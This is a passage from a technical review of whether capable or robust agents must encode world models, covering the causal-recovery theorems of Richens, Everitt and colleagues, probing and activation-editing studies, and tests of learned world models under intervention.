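Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a set of variables connected by a causal graph. The agent observes some of them and makes one decision. Its score, called utility, depends on the decision and on some of the variables, but the decision doesn't affect the variables. Classifying a medical scan is one such task, because the label a program chooses doesn't change the patient's disease.

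The environment then changes through local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. A local intervention can set the variable to a constant, shift it by a fixed amount or swap yes and no. The agent may also face a mixture of interventions, where one is chosen at random according to given probabilities. Richens and Everitt leave out interventions that make one variable depend on another, because these could create a loop in the graph, and ruling that out would require already knowing the graph.

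The agent knows which shift has happened but can't practise in the changed environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best policy for the changed environment. A regret bound of δ means the gap is at most δ under all the shifts.

### Reading a causal model from a commuter's choices

Suppose a commuter must choose between the car and the train before seeing the weather or the traffic. The table shows how many minutes better the car is in each case, counting the wet walk to the station as a disadvantage of the train.

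| | Clear road | Traffic jam |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | +20 | −30 |
| Rain | +30 | −20 |

An observer knows this table and sees which option the commuter picks, but never sees the weather or the traffic. The observer wants to know how likely a jam is under do(dry). Suppose the probability is 20 percent. The car then saves 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 minutes on average, so an optimal commuter drives. If an intervention also forces a jam, the commuter takes the train.

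The observer now mixes the two shifts, applying do(dry) alone with probability q and do(dry, jam) with probability 1 − q. The car's average advantage is 10q − 30(1 − q) minutes, which is zero at q = 0.75, so the commuter switches from the train to the car as q rises past 0.75. The observer uses this switching point to calculate A, the car's advantage under do(dry). Since 0.75A = 0.25 × 30, A is 10 minutes, which is possible only if the chance of a jam is 20 percent.

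In the same test with rain, which mixes do(rain) and do(rain, jam), the choice switches at q = 0.8. The car's advantage in the rain is therefore 5 minutes, which means jams occur half the time. Since jams are more likely under do(rain) than under do(dry), the graph has an arrow from rain to jams. Two further tests force the road to be clear or jammed. Both show a 30 percent chance of rain, so there is no arrow from jams to rain, and the observer has now recovered the whole causal model from a single yes-or-no choice.

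Theorem 1 generalises this. The optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or through what the agent observes. The proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. It assumes that no single policy is best in every possible environment, since an agent could otherwise follow that policy without knowing anything about its environment. It also excludes a few finely tuned environments. For example, if roadworks made the drive less predictable without changing its average duration, we could learn nothing about them from the choices of a commuter who cares only about the average.

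Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. A commuter who sometimes picks an option up to two minutes worse on average could switch anywhere between q = 0.7 and q = 0.8 in the dry-weather test. The observer's estimate of the chance of a jam would then fall between 14 and 25 percent in dry weather and between 44 and 55 percent in rain, so the arrow from rain to jams would still be clear. With a tolerance of eight minutes, the two ranges overlap and the observer might miss the arrow. In general, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph has no false arrows but may lack weak ones.

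Theorem 3 is the converse. An accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any shift, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is proportionally small. The planner that Ceriscioli and Mohan designed for unknown changes relies on this direction, since it starts with the correct causal model.

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The method had to identify the cause. When the regret bound was 30 percent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, it did so correctly about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Instead of training agents, the researchers calculated the optimal decision and let a simulated agent choose at random whenever the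 worse option was within the bound. The simulation shows that the recovery method tolerates sizeable errors, but not that any training method produces agents this robust.

The theorems limit what training can achieve. Suppose a program learns to diagnose a disease from symptoms and has to cope with known changes to either. It must then have learned that the disease causes the symptoms and not the reverse. But records of how often the two occur together fit both directions, so no training method can guarantee from such records alone that the program will cope, unless it makes further assumptions. Records of symptoms alone can help if they come from an environment where an intervention has changed the disease. If the intervention changes how common the symptoms are, the disease must cause the symptoms.

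### Three demanding conditions

The agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. In the commuter's case, the observer needs to know what the commuter would do if something forced a jam, not only that the commuter makes good decisions on rainy days.

The agent must also know which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the first is also needed for the second. But for some tasks, adapting to unknown changes is impossible. A commuter who sees neither weather nor traffic, and hears of no change, has to make the same choice every day and will sometimes be badly wrong. Describing the shift to the agent also gives it the variables, here rain and traffic, which an agent with only camera images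 would have to find itself.

The third condition, that the decision doesn't affect the environment, excludes ordinary reinforcement learning. When the vacuum cleaner sucks, it changes the dirt, which determines its reward. The condition simplifies the proof because the commuter faces the same chances of rain and jams whichever option they choose. If each action changed those chances differently, a single switching point might depend on several unknown probabilities.

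Richens and Everitt expected their result to hold without this condition, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that it does. By mediation they mean that actions change the environment, as when a factory robot handles tools, moves around and transforms products. They also recover the causal model by querying policies under different shifts, and their algorithm can use causal knowledge that the questioner already has. They demonstrated it with single agents and with several agents sharing an environment. This extends the result to the kind of task that reinforcement learning deals with, but it still requires a very robust agent, because the algorithm relies on an oracle that returns the optimal policy for each shift.

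### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals instead. They assumed that the agent sees the full state, that its actions change that state, and that there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The vacuum world doesn't meet the last requirement because clean cells stay clean, but it would if the robot had a fourth action, Empty, that tipped dirt back onto the current cell.

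A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching cell 2 and then sucking, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve.

To find out how often the worn motor works, one can give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can go left first, then try to suck up the dirt in cell 1 ten times and succeed at most k times. Or it can go right first, then make the same ten attempts and succeed more than k times. Between attempts, it uses Empty to put back any dirt it has picked up. Its first move shows which option it has chosen.

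Suppose suction works 80 percent of the time. In ten attempts, the probability of more than seven successes is 68 percent, so an optimal robot goes right when k is 7. The probability of at most eight successes is 62 percent, so it goes left when k is 8. Dividing the k at which it switches, 8, by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.8. Making N attempts requires a goal of depth 2N + 1, so ten attempts require a depth of 21.

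Richens and colleagues prove that the same procedure works for every transition in every environment of this kind. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.033 for goals of depth 501. Even unreliable agents reveal a lot if they can pursue long goals, since with a failure rate of 0.9 the error at depth 501 is still at most 0.1.

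The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 501 could have an error of 0.002, twice the true probability. Such an agent can be highly competent without having learned that the accident is possible. This matters to anyone who wants to use the recovered model as a safety check.

The procedure needs a separate series of goals for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 such combinations. A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states, so it would have more than 10²⁰ combinations.

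Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked well even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so none met the theorem's conditions.

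However, these agents already had explicit world models and planned with them. The recovery method had no access to the models, so the experiment shows that behaviour can reveal a model when there is one. It doesn't test whether agents trained without a model acquire one. The errors also hardly fell when the goals became deeper than 50 but fell a great deal with further training, as one would expect if the method was recovering the agents' own imperfect models.

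### What such an agent can still not know

The result does not apply to a myopic agent, which considers only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal in one step, but not how likely that is. To clean a dirty cell, the vacuum cleaner should suck whether the motor works 80 percent of the time or 20 percent, because no other action cleans anything. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability, because the same choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

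An agent that can reach every goal may still lack causal knowledge. If one part of the next state affects another within the same time step, the transition model gives only their joint probability. For example, if the vacuum cleaner's warning lamp lights as soon as dirt lands on cell 1, the same transition model would fit a world where the light caused the dirt. The model is enough for reaching goals, but not for adapting when somebody removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

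### Average performance and hidden states

Both Richens papers assume a limit on the agent's worst performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead assumes a limit on average regret and also allows agents that choose partly at random. Nayebi calls the results selection theorems because they show what internal structure good performance selects for.

Nayebi's proofs treat each goal as a bet on whether something will happen. For an event with a probability of 0.8, the best bet wins 80 percent of the time. An agent that makes the wrong bet 4 percent of the time wins 77.6 percent, which is 3 percent less than the best possible. If the event's probability were 0.55, the agent could bet wrongly about one time in six for the same relative loss. Low average regret therefore requires an agent to be right about clear cases but only weakly constrains its bets on events that are close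 to a coin flip.

When the agent sees the full state, its bets again determine an approximate transition model. Nayebi's bound on the average error shrinks as goals become deeper, except for a part proportional to the average regret. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered model also gives the effects of interventions. It doesn't give counterfactuals, for the same reason that experiments couldn't distinguish the two machines with brushes.

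The theorems also cover agents that see only part of the state, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Suppose the vacuum cleaner senses dirt only in the cell it occupies. Whether it cleaned cell 2 or left it dirty, it would see the same thing on arriving in cell 1. If its memory were also the same, it would have to make the same bet about cell 2 and would be wrong in one of the two cases. Low regret on such bets therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

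Simple bets reveal only whether an event is more likely than not, because an agent would bet the same way on events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten different lotteries and an average regret of 1 percent, the typical error is at most 0.15. This gives the probability of each event tested, but not the hidden mechanism behind the events. Recovering a compact rule for how those predictions change over time requires further assumptions.

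### Does the agent contain a model, or only determine one?

*General agents contain world models* proves that an agent's policy determines a world model. Anyone who knew how the agent would respond to every goal could calculate the environment's transition probabilities. The title suggests something different, that there is a model somewhere inside the agent. The calculation uses only the agent's choices and is the same for every agent and environment. Since it gives different answers in different environments, the information must come from the policy.

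This result is stronger than some older ones. Leonard Savage's representation theorem shows that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had beliefs and maximised its expected utility. But Richens and colleagues point out that one could also assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. They instead compare the agent's performance with what is possible in the real environment, so the recovered model has to be approximately true. In the good regulator theorem of 1970, the "model" can be a policy that always takes the same action, although the theorem is often cited as proof that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls.

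But a policy can determine a model without using one. A huge table that lists the correct action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and the transition probabilities would follow from its entries. Yet nothing in the table predicts the next state, and the agent would never simulate anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

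One reply is that no real agent could store such a table. The vacuum world with Empty has eight states and four actions, so it has 32 state-action pairs. A single sub-goal can be any set of these pairs, which gives more than four billion possible sub-goals before counting sequences. A network of limited size would need a more compact way to produce the right actions, and a transition model is an obvious candidate. This argument is plausible, but it is not part of the theorem. The proof needs only a small family of goals for each transition, and in a small environment a table could hold all the actions those goals require.

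Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable agent's activations, the values its network computes while it runs, must encode a world model because they determine the policy. The information must be somewhere in the network, but for any one goal the activations only have to contain enough to choose the next action. The recovery method combines the agent's responses to many goals, and the agent itself may never combine that information. Behaviour alone can't show whether it does, so researchers have to examine the network's internals and alter them.

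### Agents that are robust to only a few shifts

Most real agents will cope with some changes but not others. Richens and Everitt expect that such agents must still have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. How much an agent must have learned depends heavily on which changes it can handle.

Shifts that never change the best decision reveal very little, as the commuter example shows. Under do(dry), the car is better by 10 minutes on average, and under do(rain) by 5 minutes. A commuter who always drives is therefore optimal under both and under every mixture of them, without knowing how likely jams are or whether rain causes them. The observer learned about jams only by adding shifts that forced a jam, which made the train the better choice.

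Nayebi makes the corresponding point about goals, that an agent only has to learn the distinctions its tasks test. A robot trained with the bulb sometimes missing can learn to ignore the lamp. It doesn't have to learn that dirt causes the light unless some task depends on predicting the lamp.

One therefore can't infer from success on a handful of shifts that an agent has a causal model. The theorems do imply that an agent whose policy doesn't encode an accurate causal model would do badly under some local intervention or mixture of local interventions. But one can't tell from them in advance which intervention that is, or whether the agent will ever encounter it.

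## What do predictive world models represent inside?

Researchers can derive a transition model from a network's behaviour even if the network never uses that model, so they also examine its activations. They can fit a linear probe to test whether a variable can be read from the activations, or edit the activations to test whether the network's predictions depend on what they changed. They can also fine-tune the network (train it further) on a small new task to see how it extrapolates from a few examples.

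### Linear probes

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a camera, and its world model turns each image into 100 numbers, called activations. A researcher records the activations for a thousand images, along with the true state of the floor. She then keeps the network frozen and fits the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the dirt in cell 1. This weighted sum is called a linear probe. If it also works on new images, the activations contain the information in an easily accessible form. For quantities such as speed, the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

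A more flexible probe, such as a neural network, might compute the variable itself rather than read it from the trained network. Even a linear probe can succeed just because the variable was easy to read from the input, so the trained network needs to be compared with control networks. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) made this comparison for a JEPA that had learned to predict simulated fluids. Probes read the fluid's properties at least as well from two controls as from the JEPA, though one control was never shown the fluid moving and the other was trained on made-up dynamics.

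A probe also can't distinguish between variables that always have the same value. If the vacuum cleaner's warning lamp is on exactly when cell 1 is dirty, a model that stored only the lamp's state would pass a test for dirt in cell 1.

### Edits to the activations

A network may encode a variable without using it. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced a test for this with Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. Their probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations. They then changed the activations so that the probe would read a disc as the other colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

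This test can also show that a network doesn't use a quantity that a probe can read from it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A probe read the pendulum's energy almost perfectly (R² = 1.00). They then overwrote the activations along the probe's direction with the value from a state with different energy. The resulting change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy. The same happened with a body orbiting under gravity, where the probe's R² was 0.80. The pendulum's angle and speed are enough to determine its next state, so the network can predict it without using energy. When Liao and Cao trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends on energy, the correlation rose to 0.97.

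If an edit has no effect, the network may still use the variable, because it may store several copies and an edit along one direction leaves the others intact, as Liao and Cao acknowledge. An edit that does change the output may only have damaged the network by producing activations that no real input would. The evidence is convincing when the output changes as it should for that change in the variable, and equally large edits in random directions don't have the same effect.

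### Fine-tuning a model of planetary orbits

Someone who knows Newton's laws and learns the force on a planet at a few points of its orbit can work out the force at the other points. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits can do the same. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets circling a star, and recorded 1,000 observations of each system. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and it could continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

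The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1 percent of the points, but its predictions at the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and star and r is the distance between them. For five random samples of solar systems, the search found five different laws, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

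A strange formula may only mean that the transformer's errors follow no simple pattern, so it doesn't show that the transformer computes that formula. Vafa and colleagues therefore also used the inductive bias probe, a more general test that doesn't depend on finding a formula. They created 100 small datasets, each with 100 situations labelled by a different simple function of the true state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, every copy would make similar predictions for situations with similar states. But the copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

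They also gave three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were also poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced these three.

A network could predict the simulated orbits this well without Newton's law. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse from its shape, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, without calculating any force.

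### The same test on a line and a game board

In a simpler experiment, a token moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the model receives only the list of moves. From the left end, "right" and "right, right, left" lead to the same position, so a model that tracks position should give both lists the same label in any new task that depends on position. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, fine-tuned the model on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They measured how consistently the model treated lists alike when they ended at the same position, and how well it distinguished lists that ended at different positions. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for distinguishing lists, although every move it had predicted before fine-tuning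 was legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a memory after each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The transformer did no better at Othello. After training on 20 million games, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained transformer, and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which makes sense because predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart.

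This is consistent with the Othello-GPT edits, because a model can use information about the board to choose legal moves without relying on the whole board when it learns something new. Pretraining also helped with some questions about the board. The pretrained transformer correctly identified whether black or white had more discs 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the untrained one.

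### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa's transformer had learned about force and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network frozen. Their method, PhyIP, fits a single linear probe for all time steps. Across 50 test sets with unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions of the force correlated with the true values at 0.91. After the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the frozen network must have done part of the calculation.

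Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Among the neurons that changed most there, the strongest correlations with a planet's speed and distance from its star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova that the networks predicted badly. The predictions from PhyIP's probe never correlated much above 0.2 with the explosion's internal energy, but those from a fine-tuned network reached 0.71. The researchers conclude that this network learned about the energy during fine-tuning, although more flexible probes of the frozen activations also scored well above 0.2.

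The reply shows that poor predictions after fine-tuning are not evidence that a network lacks information about force. But it answers less of Vafa's argument than it suggests, because Vafa and colleagues asked how the network extrapolates when it learns something new, and probing a frozen network doesn't test that. The narrow data can explain the failure in our own solar system, which has one star, but not the nonsensical formulas, which came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of half to five times the sun's mass. The comparison between 0.91 and 0.05 may also be uneven, because the probe of the frozen network was trained on a sample of the varied pretraining orbits, while the fine-tuned network was trained on the narrow data.

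The probe also doesn't show that the network has learned Newton's law. The best formula from symbolic regression on its predictions was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines. The next two formulas had no inverse-square term, and one was three nested sines. Internò and colleagues didn't edit the activations to test whether the predicted orbits depend on the encoded force, and Liao and Cao's result for energy in an orbiting system is a reason to doubt that they do. Most likely, the network contained a rough, readable version of the force but had not learned it as a general law.

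Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) explain the original failure differently in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa's transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other. In the trained network, a linear probe recovered a bin's location from its list with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network can't calculate distances or forces. But later layers must contain better position information, since the network predicts the next position almost perfectly.

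The researchers then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise added for stability. Networks given a long history predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, while those limited to the most recent positions developed internal representations of force. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one, and a network with so little history can't just continue the curve.

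### IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The table gives the best R² from linear probes in Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks.

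| Source of the information | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

A probe can read the paddle's position directly from the pixels, so the paddle scores are not evidence about the models. The ball is a better test, because probes on raw pixels and on an untrained model both failed to find it. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, both models scored at least 0.95 for the ball.

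Even so, this is mostly evidence about how the models encode each frame, not how they predict the next one. A probe on the part of IRIS that compresses each frame already reached an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the next frame added only 0.02. Zhang didn't probe for the ball's velocity, which a model needs to predict where the ball will go.

Zhang also pushed the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predicted symbols more, with correlations of at least 0.96 in Breakout, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these variables. But a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured only how much the predictions changed, and didn't check whether pushing the ball's position to the left made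 the model draw the ball further left, as the Othello-GPT test would have done.

### Motion in video encoders

Larger models trained on video store physical variables in a more complicated way. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied the encoders of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which fills in the missing pixels. They first trained probes to tell possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy was near chance in the early layers, jumped to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. A researcher who probed only the final layer would therefore underestimate how much of this information the encoder represents.

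In videos of a single rolling ball, probes could read speed and acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. The activations used for direction overlapped with those used for spotting impossible videos no more than chance would predict. A physics simulator, by contrast, would calculate an object's motion once and use the result for both tasks. Both abilities did, however, depend on attention between nearby parts of the video. Suppressing this attention in the layers where direction first appears reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos from 78 to 62 percent, but hardly changed accuracy at recognising objects in still images.

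The direction of motion was also spread over 40 to 50 dimensions of the activations. Changing the activations along one of the probe's dimensions left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target on average, compared with 90 for a random guess. Changing all the dimensions together brought it within half a degree. Joseph and colleagues measured these errors by decoding the direction again, not by generating a video, so the results show how the encoder stores direction but not whether predictions depend on it.

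Such an encoder is harder to treat as a structural causal model because no single number in the network stands for direction. For the same reason, an edit along one dimension, such as Liao and Cao's, could miss a variable that a larger network uses.

### What the model has to predict

Liao and Cao's pendulum network didn't use energy because it could make its predictions without it, and the Othello models confused boards that had the same legal moves. In both cases, the prediction task seems to have determined what information the network used. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* by changing one part of the training at a time.

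POKEWORLD is a simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object across a flat surface. The objects look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness, so a model can infer these properties only from what happens when the finger pushes. A heavier object gains less speed from the same push. An object with high drag slows down sooner when it glides. A stiffer object pushes back on the finger with a shorter, sharper force but moves in almost the same way as a softer one.

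All the models were small JEPAs that learned to predict their own future embeddings. Some received only images, while others also received touch readings and the finger's position and velocity. Some also had to predict these readings. The table shows the R² of linear probes that predict the hidden properties from short clips that include contact.

| Inputs | Readings to predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
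|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Touch, finger motion | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Stiffness became readable when a model had to predict touch readings, even if it received only images. Receiving touch readings as input wasn't enough. A property helps a model in training only if it changes the expected value of something the model has to predict. Stiffness hardly affects how an object moves, so a model can predict future images without representing it, but not the force on the finger. None of the models extracted all the available information about these properties. A network trained specifically to estimate them from the full set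 of readings did better, reaching 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness.

For a similar reason, how far ahead a model predicts affects what it represents. An object's velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect 16 frames later. In one comparison between models that received only images, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of a real robot arm. A probe could read the current force on the arm's wrist from an untrained network that received the force as an input, with an R² of 0.91. After the network was trained to predict only its own future embeddings, the R² fell to −0.16, so the probe could no longer read the force. When the network was also trained to predict the force and the arm's position, the R² was 0.88. Without the untrained network for comparison, readers could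 easily have attributed that 0.88 to training.

Even in POKEWORLD, models didn't always correctly use the properties that a probe could read from them. An object with the lowest drag glides almost three times as far in 16 steps as one with the highest. The model in the last row of the table predicted shorter glides for objects with more drag, at almost exactly the right rate, although a linear probe could only partially read drag from it. The researchers then trained another model with extra targets from which each property was easy to calculate. A probe could read drag from this model almost perfectly during glides, but the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag.

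The most important result for planning comes from Tan and colleagues, who tested how well several models predict how much further an object moves if the finger pushes it than if the finger applies no force. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 matches a model that predicts no effect. The extra targets raised the R² for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but the error in the predicted effect didn't fall (0.68 before, 0.72 after). The researchers then froze this network and trained new output layers on simulated pairs of outcomes, with and without the push. Layers trained to predict the future embedding in each case had an error of 0.34, and giving them the object's true mass, drag and stiffness barely helped. Layers trained to predict the difference that the push made had an error of 0.19.

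## Do learned world models give right answers under intervention?

To find out whether a learned world model gives right answers under intervention, researchers have to intervene and compare the model's predictions with what actually happens. Probes can show only what the network encodes, and held-out recordings can show only how well it predicts ordinary events.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test changes one factor, holds everything else fixed, and compares the change in the model's prediction with the change in the real outcome. Suppose a car brakes from 20 metres per second. It needs about 29 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 51 metres on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4. Model A predicts 40 metres on both roads. Model B predicts 49 metres on the dry road and 71 on the wet one. Model A is off by 11 metres each time and model B by 20,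 so A would score better on an ordinary accuracy test. But B correctly predicts that the wet road adds 22 metres, while A predicts no difference. Testers should report both the error in stopping distance and the error in the predicted effect, because a driver needs to know the actual distance too.

In a simulator, the tester can easily hold everything else fixed by saving a state and running it forward twice. If the system or the model is random, two runs will differ even when nothing has changed, so the tester has to reuse the same random numbers or average over many runs.

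The model also needs information about what changed. If the tester makes the road slippery and nothing in the model's input shows it, no model could predict the longer stopping distance. At best, it could average over all the roads that fit its observations. A wrong answer counts against the model only if the action, a description or earlier observations contain information about the change. The prediction must also run long enough for the change to have an effect.

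A world model's predictions should change when an intervention alters how a scene works, but not when it alters only how the scene looks. Painting a wooden block red should leave its predicted motion the same, while hollowing it out and filling it with lead should change the prediction even though the block looks the same. Both tests are needed, because a model that ignored every change would pass only the first, and a model that reacted to every change could pass only the second. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, draw a similar line between errors in a model's output, treating a blurred texture as an aesthetic failure but a glass that shatters before anything hits it as a failure of world modelling.

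### Changing how the scene looks

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present a software platform that can change one property of a simulated task at a time. They used it to test three world models that plan by searching over action sequences on the block-pushing task Push-T. LeWM and PLDM learned their image encoders from recordings of the task, while DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder pretrained on a large collection of other images. The table shows the percentage of each model's plans that succeeded.

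| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Agent's colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block's colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent's size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block's size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Agent's shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block's shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

A new background colour doesn't change how the block moves, yet it cut the success rates of LeWM and PLDM from about 50 percent to 6 percent. The encoder may have represented the block's position incorrectly, in which case even a perfect transition model would have started from the wrong state. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models had learned the wrong mechanics. Changes of size and shape are harder to interpret because they alter both the picture and the contact between agent and block. They mostly lowered success no more than colour alone did, so unfamiliar appearance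 could account for much of their effect.

DINO-WM's success rate fell little when the agent or the block changed colour, perhaps because its encoder was trained on more varied images. But the rate was already so low without the change that it could not have fallen far. All three models succeeded much more often in the paper's main comparison on Push-T (94, 78 and 92 percent), so the table's unchanged condition was presumably a harder version of the task.

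Maes and colleagues also tested whether LeWM's prediction error could be used to predict which plans would fail. They ran LeWM on 256 trajectories in each of four settings, from familiar expert recordings to random behaviour in scenes with every visual property changed. Errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so prediction error alone could not reliably distinguish them.

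### Same picture, different physics

In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes that look nearly the same but differ in hidden physical properties. A ball rolls down a ramp into a tower that may be wood or steel, or into a cup of liquid. A robot pushes a freestanding wall with varying friction under it, or pours a liquid that may be as thin as water or as thick as honey. Physics simulators supply the true outcomes. The paper describes the results in words and gives no scores.

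They showed still images of the ramp scenes to GPT-5.5, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, and asked what would happen. It usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly, for example that a ball released from lower down would hit less hard and that honey would slosh less than water. It was less reliable at predicting which event would occur. When the ball hit a single wall of jelly low down, the wall toppled forward in the simulation, but GPT-5.5 often predicted that it would only deform or slide. The cup of water tipped and spilled in the simulation, but GPT-5.5 often predicted only that it might.

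Thorpe and colleagues count such hedged answers as failures to predict the outcome, which seems too strict. Even the most detailed prompt for the cup scene specified only an aluminium ball, released from rest, and a cup filled with water. It didn't give the cup's weight or its grip on the table, and a light cup could tip where a heavy one would stay upright. Without that information, "it might tip" can be the right answer. Thorpe and colleagues themselves argue that a model should give a conditional answer, or gather more information, when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

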